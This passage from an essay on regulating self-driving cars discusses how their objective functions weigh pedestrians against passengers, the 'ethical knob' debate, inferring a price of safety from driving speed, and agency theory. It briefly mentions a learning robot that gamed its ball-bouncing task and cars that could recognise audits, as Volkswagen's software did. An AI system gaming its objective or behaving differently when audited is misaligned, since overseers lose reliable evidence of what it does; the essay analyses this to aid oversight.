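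A regulator would therefore need to see the probabilities the car calculated and the options it compared, as well as the function it minimises. Deaths are too rare to check the car's estimates of them directly, but the same software also predicts more common events. If it predicts that someone will step out in front of the car once in 10,000 passes and this happens once in 1,000, the regulator has good reason to distrust its estimates of deaths too.

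Reed, Leiman and colleagues also want to let companies differentiate their cars according to "brand values". This is harmless for features such as how smoothly a car pulls away. But if a company could choose any weight on outsiders between 0.5 and 2, competition for passengers might push every brand towards 0.5, where expected harm is 74% above the planner's level.

### A dial for each user or one setting for everybody

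Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed in 2017 that users should control the objective through an "ethical knob", ranging from altruistic through impartial to egoistic. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued for a mandatory setting, because free choice could create a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off.

They considered unavoidable crashes, but the van case has the same structure. Suppose Ann and Ben each ride past the vans once, and each is also the pedestrian the other's car endangers. An impartial car gives outsiders a weight of one and passes at 30 km/h, while a selfish car gives them a weight of 0.1 and passes at 47.5 km/h. The table shows Ann's expected cost in cents from her delay and the danger from Ben's car.

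| | Ben's car is impartial | Ben's car is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's car is impartial | 8.3 | 17.2 |
| Ann's car is selfish | 5.9 | 14.8 |

Ann saves about 2.5 cents by choosing the selfish setting, whatever Ben chooses, and the same is true of Ben. If both choose it, each bears 14.8 cents instead of 8.3, so a mandatory impartial setting would leave both better off.

The argument assumes that Ann and Ben care only about themselves and spend as much time walking as riding. But Krügel and Uhl's participants often accepted more risk to protect others, so many users might leave the dial near the middle. People who never ride would gain even more from a mandatory setting than Ann does, while people who never walk would lose. A government could also mandate the wrong setting, and its mistake would affect every car.

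A regulator could instead let passengers keep the dial and charge them for the expected harm their setting adds. Moving from the impartial to the selfish setting adds 8.9 cents of expected harm per pass and saves Ann 2.5 cents of time, so she would not pay the charge. If she were rushing to a dying relative and valued her time at $200 an hour, she would save 25 cents and would pay. A planner would agree, because 47.5 km/h is also the lowest-cost speed when the passenger's time is worth ten times as much. A single compulsory setting can't allow for such trips. However, rich passengers would also pay to hurry when they had no special reason to.

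Either approach requires a record of which setting was active at each moment and how it affected the car. A company could obey a compulsory setting in name only, by labelling its software "impartial" while adding a "brisk" comfort mode that raises the speed. Where users can choose, it could make the egoistic setting the default and expect few people to change it.

### Published weights and revealed prices

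Published weights mean little without their units. A company might announce that its software gives collisions a weight of 1,000 and delay a weight of 1. If it measures delay in seconds, a collision counts the same as 1,000 seconds of one passenger's time, or about $5.60 at $20 an hour. The public would also need to know how the software defines a collision, how it estimates probabilities, and which hard constraints can override the score. Even then, the finished policy may not follow the weights used in training, especially if engineers kept it close to human driving.

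Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser suggest measuring accountability partly by whether a company provides decision logs, audit reports, event recorders and clear explanations of what the car did. These would help investigators after a crash, but a company could provide all of them without revealing how much harm it accepts to save a minute of travel. A regulator that only checked whether the records existed would therefore learn little about the cars' objective.

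A regulator can also work out the price of safety from how a car drives, even if the company publishes nothing. Suppose the car passes the vans at 35 km/h. Compared with 30 km/h, this saves 0.95 cents of time per pass and adds 1.02 expected deaths per billion passes, so the car's policy implies a value of at most $9.3 million per death. Going at 40 km/h would have saved another 0.71 cents per pass and added another 1.57 expected deaths per billion passes, so staying at 35 km/h implies a value of at least about $4.6 million per death.

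This calculation depends on the regulator's estimate of the danger. If the true danger is three times the estimate, the true implied price is a third of the calculated figure. The estimate also has to fit the particular car. A car whose better sensors halve the danger should pass at 34 km/h, so a higher speed doesn't prove that its maker puts a lower price on safety.

A regulator can reduce this problem by comparing the same car's behaviour in two places. Suppose the car's speed on an empty bend implies a value of $12 million for a passenger's life, and its speed past the vans implies $4 million for a pedestrian's. If the regulator's estimates are wrong by the same factor in both places, the ratio is still right, and the car gives outsiders about a third of the weight it gives its passengers.

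A company could defeat such an audit by programming its cars to recognise it. Volkswagen did this with diesel emissions, as regulators revealed in 2015. Its software detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during them. An auditor of driving policies would therefore want speeds from ordinary trips, at places the company couldn't predict. The auditor would also need data on traffic and what the car had detected, because if a car slowed for a queue, its speed isn't evidence of how much weight the policy gives a child's safety.

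### Paying for results or checking behaviour

Liability bases a company's incentives on results, while speed rules and audits apply to what its cars do. Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser connect this choice to agency theory, the branch of economics that studies how one party (the principal) can get another (the agent) to act in its interest. The principal can tie payment to outcomes or spend money on monitoring behaviour. Di and colleagues apply the theory mainly to training cars and to contracts between car manufacturers and robotaxi operators, but a regulator dealing with a company faces the same choice.

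They recommend asking whether anyone can specify the right behaviour in advance, and whether anyone can measure the outcome within a reasonable time. Stopping at a stop sign is easy to specify, so a regulator can check it directly. Merging is hard to specify but easier to judge by its results. The right speed past the vans is hard to specify because it depends on the street, and hard to judge by its results because deaths are too rare to measure.

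The obvious compromise is to reward companies for reducing more common events, such as injuries or hard braking, but companies could then improve their scores without making their cars safer. Machine learning has a similar problem. Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser mention a robot that researchers built to bounce a ball on a racket, which instead tried to lift the racket with the ball resting on it. A company penalised for each hard stop could raise the threshold at which its cars brake hard, which would improve its record but put pedestrians at greater risk. Injury counts are harder to manipulate, although a company could still lower them by avoiding the streets where injuries are most likely.

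Agency theory also offers a way to separate good driving from luck. When several agents do similar work in similar conditions, the principal can compare their results. If injuries fall by 20% in both of a city's robotaxi fleets during a dry winter, the weather is a likely explanation. If they fall in only one fleet, its driving policy is probably part of the reason. Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser suggest using such comparisons to train a group of cars, but have not tested this. They note that the method can fail when the agents' actions affect how strongly their results are correlated. This may happen with two fleets that constantly meet in traffic, since one fleet's caution can improve the other's safety record.

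Agency theory offers little general guidance on how to combine the two methods. One possibility is to charge companies for the predicted harm of every pass and also make them pay damages after real crashes. The charge would be 1.7 cents at 30 km/h and 5.3 cents at 40 km/h. A company that earned the full value of its passengers' time would then choose 30 km/h even before a fatal crash, and could not escape the charge by going bankrupt after a disaster. But if the regulator underestimated the danger by a factor of ten, companies could pay every charge in full and still pass at 47 km/h. Damages would correct for that, because they depend on how many people the cars actually hurt. The regulator could subtract the charges already paid from the damages, so that companies would not pay twice for the same harm.
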